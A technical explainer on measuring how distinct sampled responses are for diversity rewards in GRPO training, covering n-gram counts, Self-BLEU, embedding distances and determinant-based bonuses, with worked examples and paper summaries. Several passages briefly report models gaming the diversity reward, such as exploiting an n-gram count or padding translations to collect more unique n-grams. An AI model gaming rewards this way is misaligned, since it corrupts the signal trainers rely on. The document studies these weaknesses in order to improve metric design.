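# Measuring whether sampled responses are distinct, for use as a training reward

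## Groups of sampled responses and what it means to reward a distinct one

Reinforcement learning is a late stage of language model training. The model writes responses to prompts, a checking program or a second model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many training runs now draw several responses to the same prompt and compare them. Each complete response is called a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *sample group*, commonly of eight.

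Sampling responses in groups makes it possible to reward a response for being different from the others. Some methods give extra reward to a good response that the rest of its group does not repeat, in the hope of keeping the model's output varied. These methods need a *distinctness measure*, a rule for determining how different a response is from the rest of its group. The rule may count shared word sequences or compute distances between embeddings (vectors that a neural network assigns to texts, so that similar texts lie close together). It may also use a classifier trained to recognise equivalent responses, or a general language model prompted to sort responses into clusters. Researchers disagree about which of these to use, partly because they disagree about what "different" should mean.

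### How a group becomes a training signal

The usual method for training on groups is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical problems. It turns each rollout's score r into an *advantage*, the number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that rollout:

advantage = (r − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

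Every token of the rollout receives the same advantage, which makes the rollout more probable if positive and less probable if negative. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict the expected score on a prompt, but GRPO uses the group mean instead. Shao and colleagues drew 64 outputs per question, whereas eight is now common. Some later versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation.

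If all scores in a group are equal, the formula gives every response an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows in an appendix. This happens whether the responses are all right or all wrong.

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts different ways of solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two rollouts may both apply the quadratic formula, one writing out every step and the other skipping some, while a third factors the expression. The first two differ only in presentation. The following group of eight, which I use as an example from here on, is invented and based on that contrast.

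| Attempt | Method | How it reads | Roots given | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quadratic formula | Every step written out | 2 and 3 | Yes |
| 2 | Quadratic formula | Jumps straight to (5 ± 1)/2 | 2 and 3 | Yes |
| 3 | Quadratic formula | Long prose, checks the roots at the end | 2 and 3 | Yes |
| 4 | Quadratic formula | Works out the discriminant first | 2 and 3 | Yes |
| 5 | Quadratic formula | Almost nothing but symbols | 2 and 3 | Yes |
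| 6 | Quadratic formula | Sign error at the start | −2 and −3 | No |
| 7 | Quadratic formula | Adds under the root instead of subtracting | −1 and 6 | No |
| 8 | Factoring | Writes (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 | 2 and 3 | Yes |

Suppose a checker gives 1 for correct roots and 0 otherwise. The mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Attempt 8 gets the same advantage as attempts 1 to 5, just as it would have if it had also used the formula.

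### Why equal reward can narrow the output

*DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between quality and diversity, because a single correctness score does not distinguish between two sound solutions with different reasoning. The score does not favour the formula over factoring, but sampling makes this lack of distinction a problem.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) argues that training with a right-or-wrong reward favors whichever correct solution is already more common. The training objective is the total probability that the model places on correct outputs. A model that always uses the formula reaches the maximum, and so does one that divides its attempts evenly between the formula and factoring. Since both score the same, the dynamics of training determine which one results. In a group of K samples, a correct solution with probability p appears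 K × p times on average, and each appearance pushes its probability up once. The more common solution gets more of these pushes, so it becomes even more common. For two correct solutions, the expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio at each update is proportional to the gap between their probabilities, so the drift speeds up as the gap widens.

Eventually, rare solutions stop appearing. A method with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and in the other groups only other methods are reinforced. Lochab and colleagues observed this cycle in a toy model with three correct outputs, where they could read every probability exactly. The probability mass ended up on the output that was most likely at the start, or on one determined by chance when all three started equally likely.

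Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar result without sampling noise. In their idealised model, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j, where p is probability and a is advantage. If both outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other. Sinha et al. call collapse unavoidable, which seems too strong for equally good answers, because once every attempt succeeds, all advantages are zero and the probabilities stop changing, possibly with some variety left. The loss of variety happens on prompts where the model still fails some of the time.

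The theory is also limited because Lochab and colleagues treat correct and incorrect outputs as separate items. In the eight attempts, the five correct uses of the formula receive a total of +2.89 against +0.58 for factoring, which is the imbalance the proofs describe. But the two failures also used the formula, and their −3.46 brings the total for all seven formula attempts to −0.58. Since a real network shares its weights between correct and incorrect outputs, failures with one method may well push it towards another.

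### Pass@k

Much of the evidence for narrowing comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to evaluate a model that writes short programs. The model solved 28.8% of the test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

Drawing k answers once and checking whether any is right gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and compute for each problem

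pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections that contain only failures. In the example n is 8 and c is 6. Of the 28 possible pairs of attempts, a single pair (6 and 7) contains no correct answer, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or about 0.964. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.75 and compute 1 − 0.25², which gives 0.938. That shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low, because averaging over uncertain success rates inflates the estimated chance of repeated failure.

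Variety matters more as k grows. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. But pass@k is only an indirect sign of variety. On any single problem it depends only on the success rate, so replacing attempt 8 with another correct use of the formula would leave it at 0.964. Variety helps across many problems, because a model with a second method still has some chance of solving the ones where its usual method fails.

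In the original GRPO work, Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote among samples but not pass@k. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a two-layer toy network with GRPO and found that the algorithm reinforced correct solutions more when they were already likely. During training, the network's pass@32 rose at the training difficulty but fell in harder settings.

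### How much variety post-training removes

In full-sized models, the loss of diversity can be large. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on 10,000 prompts from real chats, using a reward model to score quality. They then tested it on NoveltyBench, which samples repeated answers to open-ended prompts and counts those that differ in substance. The count fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while the model's win rate on a general instruction benchmark rose from 31.9% to 48.7%. The count for a 70-billion-parameter version, which started out much less varied, fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

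Other training stages besides reinforcement learning also reduce output diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage after basic pretraining, on 15 tasks with 16 outputs per prompt. They measured diversity mainly as the average distance between sentence embeddings. The "Think" model finished with 38% of the base model's diversity and the "Instruct" model with 34%. Think lost 62% in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written examples, and its reinforcement learning stage restored 4 points. Instruct lost 38% in fine-tuning, 23% in training on preferred and rejected answers, and 5% in reinforcement learning. Models that went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning retained 93%. These figures are averages, and the losses on some tasks were much larger. On school-level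 word problems, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

Some of the lost variety was among incorrect outputs. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on only the correct outputs, 57 to 64% of the drop in mathematics remained, but less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems. They removed the reasoning before comparing answers, so their figures might not show the loss of a solution method such as factoring.

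Their results also show that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. On a creative-writing task, the Think model's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only word sequences would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

### A distance or a verdict

Distinctness measures take two forms. One assigns a graded distance to each pair of rollouts. A rollout's distinctness is then its average distance from the other members of the group:

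distinctness of rollout i = [sum of d(i, j) over all other rollouts j] / (n − 1)

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) train one of their comparison models with a measure of this form. Their d is the cosine distance between embeddings, which ranges from 0 to 1 in their version.

The alternative is to judge, yes or no, whether two rollouts are equivalent. Grouping the equivalent ones divides the sample group into non-overlapping clusters, called a *partition*. Li and colleagues illustrate this with four short jokes about programming. Two rely on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two are unlike anything else in the group. Each "bug" joke is distinct from two of the other three jokes and scores 2/3, while the remaining two jokes score 1 each. Albalak and colleagues, who train a second comparison model on this measure, write the score as (G − cluster size)/(G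 − 1), where G is the size of the group. This is the same average as before, with every distance forced to be 0 or 1.

With graded distances, a group of paraphrases still earns a little credit for each change of wording, and a large difference counts for more than a slight one. A partition gives no credit for rewording within a cluster and treats all clusters as equally far apart, so the reward depends on where the cluster boundaries are drawn. A program can turn distances into same-or-different verdicts by setting a threshold, but it cannot recover the distances from the verdicts. Pairwise verdicts may also conflict. If A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C, the program needs another rule to form clusters. Hu and colleagues avoid that step by having a language model sort the whole group at once.

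Whichever form it takes, the measure makes a rollout's reward depend on the other rollouts in its group, which changes the effect of subtracting the group mean. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that GRPO weakens a diversity bonus added to the quality score when the bonus is based on symmetric pairwise distances. With two rollouts, both receive the same bonus because the distance between them is the same in either direction, so subtracting the mean cancels it. With eight rollouts, the bonus keeps 3/7 of its intended weight, and the fraction stays below one half for any group size. A disappointing training run may therefore be due more to GRPO's arithmetic than to a fault in the measure.

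### What the eight attempts require

To reward variety of method, a measure has to distinguish attempt 8 from attempts 1 to 5. This is difficult because attempt 8 starts from the same equation and ends with the same roots. The measure also has to group attempts 1 to 5 together, even though one is long prose and another is almost entirely symbols.

Attempts 6 and 7 are hard to classify because they use the same method as the first five but reach different final answers. A rule that compared final answers would put each failure in its own cluster and group the factoring attempt with the correct uses of the formula, which is the opposite of what the reward is meant to do. A *quality gate*, which gives credit for distinctness only to correct or sufficiently good responses, would stop the two failures from earning a bonus, but it would not settle whether they count as neighbours. Counting them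 gives the formula's cluster seven members instead of five and also changes attempt 8's average distance from the group.

Whether factoring should count as different depends on what the responses are for. A second method doesn't help a person who only wants the roots, but someone training a model for harder problems, where the first method may fail, has reason to reward it.

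## The case for counting shared word sequences

The simplest distinctness measures compare wording. They break each response into *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and count how many the responses share. Responses that share fewer n-grams count as more distinct.

The main argument for these measures is that nothing in them is learned. A given group of responses gets the same scores on any machine and at any point in training, and anyone who doubts a score can list the n-grams behind it. An embedding model, a trained classifier or a language model judge has biases from its training data, which may go unnoticed until a training run already depends on them. N-gram counts have faults too, but a person can identify most of them on paper. The counts also take little computing time.

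### Distinct-n and Self-BLEU

The two standard counts are older than GRPO. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, were trying to improve chat models that answered almost everything with "I don't know". On film subtitles, four stock phrases made up 32% of all the replies. To track progress, they counted

distinct-n = number of different n-grams in the output / total number of tokens in the output

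for single words and for pairs. Dividing by length keeps long replies from winning just by being long. When they changed the selection rule to favour replies specific to the message, distinct-2 on Twitter conversations rose from 0.107 to 0.270.

The division doesn't entirely remove the effect of length, because the ratio still falls as a text grows and common words recur. Linguists already knew of this problem with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, treats n-gram repetition counts as a generalisation of that ratio and mentions a later measure designed for comparing texts of different lengths.

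Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that compares a candidate text with a reference. For each n-gram length up to a chosen maximum, BLEU measures the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and lowers the result if the candidate is shorter than the reference. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, scored each generated text against all the others and averaged the scores, so a high Self-BLEU means a repetitive collection. They wanted to detect collapse in text generators trained against a second network, which is itself trained to distinguish their output from real text. With n-grams of up to four words, an ordinary language model scored 0.583 and one of these generators, LeakGAN, scored 0.848.

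Self-BLEU is easy to inspect, but it has still had errors. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports that, in the official code, the scored texts and the comparison texts came from the same set only on the first evaluation. A reader of the code could find that fault, while a bias in a neural network's weights would be harder to find.

### A score for each response

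Distinct-n and Self-BLEU rate a whole collection, but a training reward has to rate each response separately. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li and colleagues test this form:

uniqueness of response i = number of different n-grams found only in response i / total number of n-grams in response i

The score is 0 if every n-gram also appears somewhere else in the group and 1 if none does. Li and colleagues trained with n = 4, and in mathematics the model learned to exploit the count.

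Three one-line answers to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 illustrate how the formula behaves. Two use the quadratic formula and one factors. Because the answers are so short, n is 2. Each answer has ten words, so it has nine pairs of adjacent words.

| Method | Answer | Pairs found nowhere else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | use the quadratic formula so x is 2 or 3 | use the | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| Formula | apply the quadratic formula so x is 2 or 3 | apply the | 1/9 = 0.11 |
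| Factoring | factor the left side so x is 2 or 3 | factor the, the left, left side, side so | 4/9 = 0.44 |

Here the count ranks the responses correctly, since factoring scores four times as high as either use of the formula. Surface measures work well when a model writes in a consistent style, because a new method then introduces new words.

If the second answer is reworded as "plugging into the quadratic formula gives roots 2 and 3", it still has nine pairs, but only "the quadratic" and "quadratic formula" occur elsewhere. Its score therefore rises from 0.11 to 7/9, or 0.78. The factoring answer stays at 0.44, so a paraphrase now scores as the most distinct answer in the group.

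Li, Galley and colleagues had already met this problem when they added a technique that selects against overlapping words. They report in a footnote that it gave them more varied wording but not more varied meaning, such as "I haven't a clue" in place of "I don't know". Human judges also preferred their best model to an older translation-based system, even though the older system had a higher distinct-2 (0.351 versus 0.270).

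### Comparing equations in mathematics

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also relies on surface comparison. Its method, DIVER, adds a diversity bonus to GRPO and has two ways of computing it, one of which compares a part of the text that paraphrasing doesn't change. The other, textual diversity, is a response's average distance from the rest of its group, with 1 − BLEU(i, j) as the distance. It has the same weakness to paraphrase as the unique n-gram share. BLEU's penalty for short candidates adds another weakness, because it can make a terse solution look very different from a long one. If one response exactly copies the first half of another, all its n-grams match, but the penalty multiplies its BLEU score by e⁻¹, about 0.37, so its distance from the text it copies is about 0.63.

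For equational diversity, a program collects every formula between the markers that LaTeX, a typesetting language, uses to enclose mathematics. It then computes

equational diversity of i = number of formulas found only in response i / number of formulas in response i

with a score of 0 for a response that has no formulas. In mathematics this gets closer to the method, because a method leaves its trace in the equations. In the group of eight attempts, suppose that attempt 2 contains x = (5 ± 1)/2, x = 2 and x = 3, and that attempt 3 surrounds the same three equations with long prose. Attempt 8 has (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 and the two roots. Among these three, both formula attempts score 0 and factoring scores 1/3, however the prose is worded.

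The improvement is limited because the program compares equations as strings. If attempt 1 is added to the comparison and includes two intermediate steps that no other attempt wrote out, two of its five equations are unique and it scores 0.40, again ahead of the factoring attempt. Writing (x − 3)(x − 2) = 0 would also count as new. The program extracts equations fairly reliably, finding 87 of the 95 in five responses checked by hand.

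Mistakes also create unusual equations, so attempts 6 and 7 could easily earn the highest equational diversity in the group. They get no bonus because DIVER uses a quality gate. DIVER caps the diversity score at 0.65 and multiplies it by 0.1, so the bonus adds at most 0.065 to the 1 point for a correct answer. The 0.1 weight also shrinks during training.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that adding the diversity reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof relies on a classic result about bonuses that cancel out over a whole episode. But by their own derivation, the diversity reward doesn't cancel, because summing it over a response leaves the diversity score of the finished text. It therefore favours distinct answers among the correct ones, as a diversity bonus should.

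### What DIVER gained

The main experiments train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with eight rollouts per problem. The closest baseline is GRPO without the diversity bonus but with the same loosened limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

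| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no diversity bonus | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| DIVER, textual diversity | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| DIVER, equational diversity | 43.0 | 56.5 |
| DIVER, both | 43.1 | 58.8 |

Equations did slightly better than words in mathematics and worse elsewhere. We would expect this if equations track mathematical method, but a gap of 0.7 points is too small to establish it. The gain in mathematics over plain GRPO also appeared on four other base models, where it ranged from 1.3 to 1.7 points.

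DIVER's advantage on some benchmarks grew with more attempts per problem. On the 2025 AIME, its pass@32 was 48.9%, compared with 42.2% for the baseline, averaged over three repeats. The test has only 30 problems, so DIVER solved two more on average.

In a separate experiment, Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested their metrics without the bonus. They sampled twice as many responses as they needed, then trained one model on the half that the metrics rated most diverse and another on the least diverse half. Both runs used ordinary GRPO and the same amount of sampling. The high-diversity model scored 1.8 points higher in mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. Surface differences therefore carry some information useful for training, even if they often reflect wording.

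It is less clear how much of that information concerns method. Hu, Zhang and colleagues compared the outputs of four trained models and found that textual diversity, equational diversity and embedding similarity all ranked them in the same order. They conclude that their metrics capture meaning. Four averages are weak evidence for that, and metrics that rank models in the same order may still disagree about two particular responses. Karouzos and colleagues found that word-sequence diversity and embedding diversity moved in opposite directions on creative writing.

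In the same comparison, the baseline, which received no diversity bonus, was more varied than DIVER on both of DIVER's own measures (0.805 against 0.702 for text, and 0.575 against 0.477 for equations) but less accurate. DIVER's higher accuracy therefore didn't come simply from more surface variety. The quality gate may explain the gain, because it directs the bonus to variety among correct solutions.

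### Literary translation, where the wording matters

A paraphrase that earns a bonus is a false positive in mathematics, but in literary translation it may be what the trainer wants. The source sentence fixes the meaning, so eight good translations of it all mean the same thing. A perfect classifier of meaning would put them in one cluster, and none would earn credit for distinctness. "He closed the door" and "He pulled the door shut" differ in a way that matters to a translator, and an n-gram count detects the difference.

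Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, applied this to the open model Qwen3-14B. They first trained it on 50,000 sentence pairs from Turkish–English books, or 30,000 from German–English books, and then ran GRPO on 5,000 further sentences with groups of eight translations. The reward is a weighted sum of BLEU against a human translation (0.3), the score from COMET, a neural network that rates translation quality (0.4), diversity (0.2) and a length penalty (0.1). They added the length penalty because in early experiments the model raised its diversity reward by producing longer translations, which contained more unique n-grams.

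They tested two diversity rewards in separate runs. One is 1 minus the average BLEU overlap with the other translations, which is DIVER's textual diversity under the name of Self-BLEU. The other is a *leave-one-out* reward, which asks how much the group's distinct-2 changes when one translation is removed:

reward = 0.5 + 5 × (distinct-2 of the whole group − distinct-2 of the group without translation i)

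with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of pairs. For eight translations of equal length, a little algebra turns the bracket into one eighth of the difference between two quantities: the share of translation i's pairs that are unique to it, and the distinct-2 of the other seven. So this reward is close to the unique n-gram share. A translation scores above 0.5 only if it is fresher than the rest of the group is on average.

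Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör measured the outcome mainly with MTLD, the average length of the stretches over which a text keeps its type-token ratio above a threshold. Higher values mean a richer vocabulary. They used two controls without a diversity reward. One divided that reward's weight between BLEU and COMET, and the other kept the weight but replaced the reward with zeros.

| Direction | Before GRPO | Weight shared out | Zeros in the slot | Self-BLEU reward | Leave-one-out reward |
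|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English | 96.3 | 133.1 | 128.4 | 145.2 | 154.6 |
| German to English | 91.6 | 111.4 | 113.7 | 127.1 | 122.0 |
| English to German | 142.5 | 199.2 | 172.8 | 193.3 | 197.8 |
| English to Turkish | 166.8 | 201.8 | 915.7 | 1086.3 | 1101.9 |

For translation into English, both diversity rewards beat both controls. The German results are ambiguous because one control did better than either reward. The very high Turkish figures are the least trustworthy. The two controls differ by a factor of more than four, even though neither rewarded diversity, and another run with the Self-BLEU weight halved to 0.1 had an MTLD of only 133.3. Each setting had only one training run, so we can't tell how much of this is chance.

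The Self-BLEU reward reduced quality only slightly, as measured by automatic scores. Compared with the zero-filled control, it lowered BLEU by 0.5 to 1.2 points and changed COMET by at most 0.003. Some loss of BLEU is almost unavoidable, because translations that all match the same human reference also match each other. No human readers judged the translations, so it is unknown whether the richer vocabulary improves the prose.

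During training, the reward compared eight translations of the same sentence. At test time, the model produced one translation per sentence, always choosing the most probable next token, and MTLD measured how varied the vocabulary was across the whole output. The gains in translation into English therefore suggest that rewarding differences among samples also made the model's default wording more varied, which is more useful to a translator than eight different drafts.

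The argument also applies to other tasks where the content is given and only the wording should vary, such as rewriting a paragraph in several styles. In these tasks, a surface measure directly rewards varied wording. It doesn't distinguish an apt word from a merely unusual one, so quality rewards are still needed. When Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör raised the diversity weight to 0.6 for English-to-Turkish translation and lowered the weights on BLEU and COMET, the BLEU score fell from 9.04 to 3.34.

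## The case for distance between embeddings

Embedding measures compare vectors, produced by a network called an encoder, instead of words. The encoder should place "use the quadratic formula" close to "plugging into the quadratic formula". Rewording of this kind makes an n-gram count overstate how different two responses are.

The approach is also convenient, because good encoders are freely available and nobody has to label pairs of responses as same or different. The program encodes each response once, and simple arithmetic then gives all 28 distances in a group of eight. The basic measure needs no threshold. It is also graded, so a response that moves partway towards a new method can earn partial credit even when a yes-or-no rule would still group it with the rest.

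### Cosine distance

The usual distance depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cosine(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

cosine distance = 1 − cosine(u, v)

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles, and 2 for opposite vectors. Some methods halve the distance to keep it between 0 and 1.

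### Four ways to combine the distances

A training reward must be a single number for each response or group, and there are several ways to compute one from a table of distances.

- *Mean pairwise distance* averages over all the pairs in the group. The score of one response is its average distance from the others.
- *Nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from a response to the one most like it.
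- *Marginal contribution* is the group's mean pairwise distance minus what that mean would be without the response.
- The *determinant* applies to the whole similarity matrix, the square table L that holds the cosine of every pair. It equals the squared volume of the solid whose edges are the response vectors (scaled to length 1). For two responses with cosine c it is 1 − c², which is 0 for duplicates and 1 for vectors at right angles.

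Two invented groups of four responses show how much the choice matters. The first group has two pairs of identical responses, with the embeddings of one pair at right angles to those of the other. In the second group, the embeddings of any two responses have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

| Rule | Two identical pairs | Four responses, all cosines 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.667 | 0.5 |
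| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.5 |
| Marginal contribution of each response | 0 | 0 |
| Determinant | 0 | 0.3125 |

In the first group, four of the six pairs are at distance 1 and two are at distance 0, so the mean is 4/6. This is higher than the second group's mean, even though the first group contains only two different responses. The nearest-neighbour distance and the determinant give the duplicates zero. The marginal contribution doesn't separate the groups, because removing any response doesn't change the mean.

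All four responses in each of these groups have the same score, so GRPO would cancel the bonus under any of the rules. The disagreement between the rules affects GRPO when one group contains both kinds of response. An example is a group of six responses in which two are identical and the other four have cosines of 0.5 with each other and 0 with the identical pair.

| Rule | Each duplicate | Each of the other four |
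|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the others | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.50 |
| Marginal contribution, with negative values set to 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Determinant bonus (explained below) | 0.41 | 0.56 |

Whether the first and third rules are wrong here depends on what the vectors represent. If the duplicates both use factoring and the other four responses are versions of the quadratic formula, factoring is the rarer method and average distance rightly favours it. A nearest-neighbour reward would give factoring no reward once the model sampled it twice. But if the other four use four different methods, average distance gives the highest reward to the only redundant pair, because it measures how far each response is from the others and not, as the determinant does, how many directions the set covers.

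The marginal-contribution reward comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*. They train a model to rewrite worked solutions in the style a base model would naturally use, so that training the base model on the rewrites does less damage to its other skills. A rewrite that fails a check of its answer and reasoning earns no diversity reward and is left out of the calculation.

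The name suggests a reward for adding something that the group lacks, but a little algebra shows that it is closely related to average distance. For a group of m responses, with m at least 3,

marginal contribution of i = 2 × (average distance of i − mean pairwise distance of the group) / (m − 2)

Wang and colleagues set negative values to zero, so responses farther out than average get a reward proportional to the excess, and the rest get none. This reward misses duplicates in the same way the mean does.

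Their full method kept most of the gain in mathematics and lost much less general ability. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning on the original solutions raised the average mathematics score from 18.9 to 21.8 and lowered the general score from 45.2 to 37.3. Fine-tuning on the rewrites gave 21.1 and 43.2. These results come from the whole reward, in which diversity is one of three parts. Another part directly rewards text to which the base model assigns high probability, and this could account for much of the protection of the general score.

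### Discounting crowded answers

*DRA-GRPO* uses the distances to shrink rewards instead of adding a bonus:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + sum of the response's cosines with the rest of the group)

The sum is a "graph-cut" measure of how much one item overlaps with a set. For a group of n responses, the denominator equals n − (n − 1) × average distance, so this rule ranks equally good responses in the same order as average distance does.

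Suppose, using invented values, that in the group of eight attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0, the seven that use the formula have cosines of 0.9 with each other and 0.7 with the factoring attempt. The denominator is 7.1 for a formula attempt and 5.9 for factoring, so a correct formula attempt now gets a reward of 0.141 and factoring gets 0.169. After GRPO's standardisation, the advantages are about +0.50 for each correct formula attempt, +0.95 for factoring and −1.71 for the two failures. Without the adjustment, every correct attempt had +0.58. A modest difference in similarity has made the factoring attempt's advantage nearly twice that of a correct formula attempt.

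*DRA-GRPO* justifies the division by analogy with inverse propensity scoring, which corrects a biased sample by weighting each item by the inverse of its probability of being sampled. If the denominator measured how common a solution is, dividing by it would cancel the drift towards common solutions that Lochab and colleagues described.

The correction works fully only if the encoder separates methods cleanly. With cosines of 1 within a method and 0 between methods, the denominators would be 7 for the formula attempts and 1 for factoring. The five correct formula attempts would receive a total reward of 0.71, and factoring would receive 1. With the invented cosines above, the totals are 0.70 and 0.17, a ratio of about 4.2 to 1. The ratio under plain correctness rewards is 5 to 1, so the discount removes only a small part of the imbalance. High cosines throughout the group are more likely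 than clean separation, because responses to the same question have a lot in common.

The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 7,000 problems. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 54.8% with GRPO and 56.7% with the adjustment. With Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, accuracy was 56.0% without the adjustment and 58.2% with it. On a newer 4-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.9 and 0.8 points.

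Nearly all of the GRPO gain in average accuracy comes from solving three more problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, which is two more problems out of 30, and on AMC 2023 from 72.5% to 75.0%, which is one more out of 40. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 0.2 points, and on Minerva and OlympiadBench it didn't change. The Dr. GRPO gain is spread a little more widely, with increases of 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 1.7 on OlympiadBench.

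### Rewarding volume

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, argue that average distance is the wrong target because a model can maximise it with a few tight, widely separated clusters. Their method, DQO, uses the determinant instead. For each group, training aims to maximise

sum of the quality scores + α × log det(L)

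where α sets the weight of diversity. They also give the objective a geometric reading. If each vector's direction stands for the content of a response and its length grows with the response's quality, the best policy favours groups whose vectors enclose a large volume, and long vectors in different directions do that.

Duplicates make the solid flat, and so does any set of vectors that spans fewer dimensions than it has vectors. Three vectors in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others, have a mean cosine distance of 1.5 but a determinant of 0. Chen and colleagues consider this a strength because it pushes the model to use more of the embedding space. But two opposite vectors also have a determinant of 0, although no pair could be farther apart. This would matter little if encoders rarely produced strongly negative cosines between answers to the same prompt.

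A single pair of duplicates makes det(L) zero, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which would make the training signal unusable. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, to L. In the two groups of four from the worked example, det(L + I) is 9 for the identical pairs and 11.81 for the evenly spread responses. The evenly spread responses still score higher, but the penalty for duplication is now mild.

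To give each response its own bonus, they compare the determinant with and without it:

bonus of response i = α × log [det(L + I) / det(L + I without response i)]

With α = 1 and a group of four, a response whose embedding is at right angles to the other three gets a bonus of log 2, or 0.69. If all four responses are identical, each gets log 1.25, or 0.22. The bonus in the six-response example comes from this formula.

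The identity matrix affects accuracy as well as numerical stability. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Chen and colleagues trained with α = 2 and then multiplied the identity matrix by 0.1, which brings the penalty for duplicates closer to its original severity. Accuracy with one attempt fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. The version that works in practice is a compromise between the pure volume measure and one that penalizes duplicates less.

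Chen and colleagues compared the determinant directly with mean distance in a small experiment. They trained a model to recommend a city to visit, with a short reason, then sampled 100 answers from each trained version.

| Training | Cities recommended | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, quality only | 2 | Tokyo (97), New York (3) |
| DQO with mean pairwise distance | 4 | New Orleans (48), Asheville (37) |
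| DQO with the determinant | 11 | Budapest (45), Chiang Mai (22), New Orleans (19) |

The mean-distance model settled mainly on two cities, as expected from the argument about clusters. But comparing 4 cities with 11 overstates the difference, because seven of the eleven appeared only once. The chance that two random answers name different cities is about 6% for plain GRPO, 62% for mean distance and 71% for the determinant. Most of the gain came from rewarding embedding distance at all, and using the determinant instead of the mean added less. The test also covered only one prompt.

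On ordinary tasks, Chen and colleagues trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with groups of four responses. They scored quality with a reward model even in mathematics, because a simple correctness reward did not penalize irrelevant text after the answer. On GSM8K, DQO had a pass@1 of 76.3% and a pass@10 of 91.2%, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% for GRPO. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the average reward rose from 5.65 to 5.92 and the best reward among ten responses rose from 8.39 to 8.74.

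A bonus for randomness in the choice of each token uses no embeddings, yet it did slightly better than DQO on GSM8K, with a pass@1 of 77.0% and a pass@10 of 92.6%. On Dolly, however, its average reward was only 4.71. Embedding distance therefore wasn't necessary for the improvement in mathematics, but the same reward also worked on open-ended instructions.

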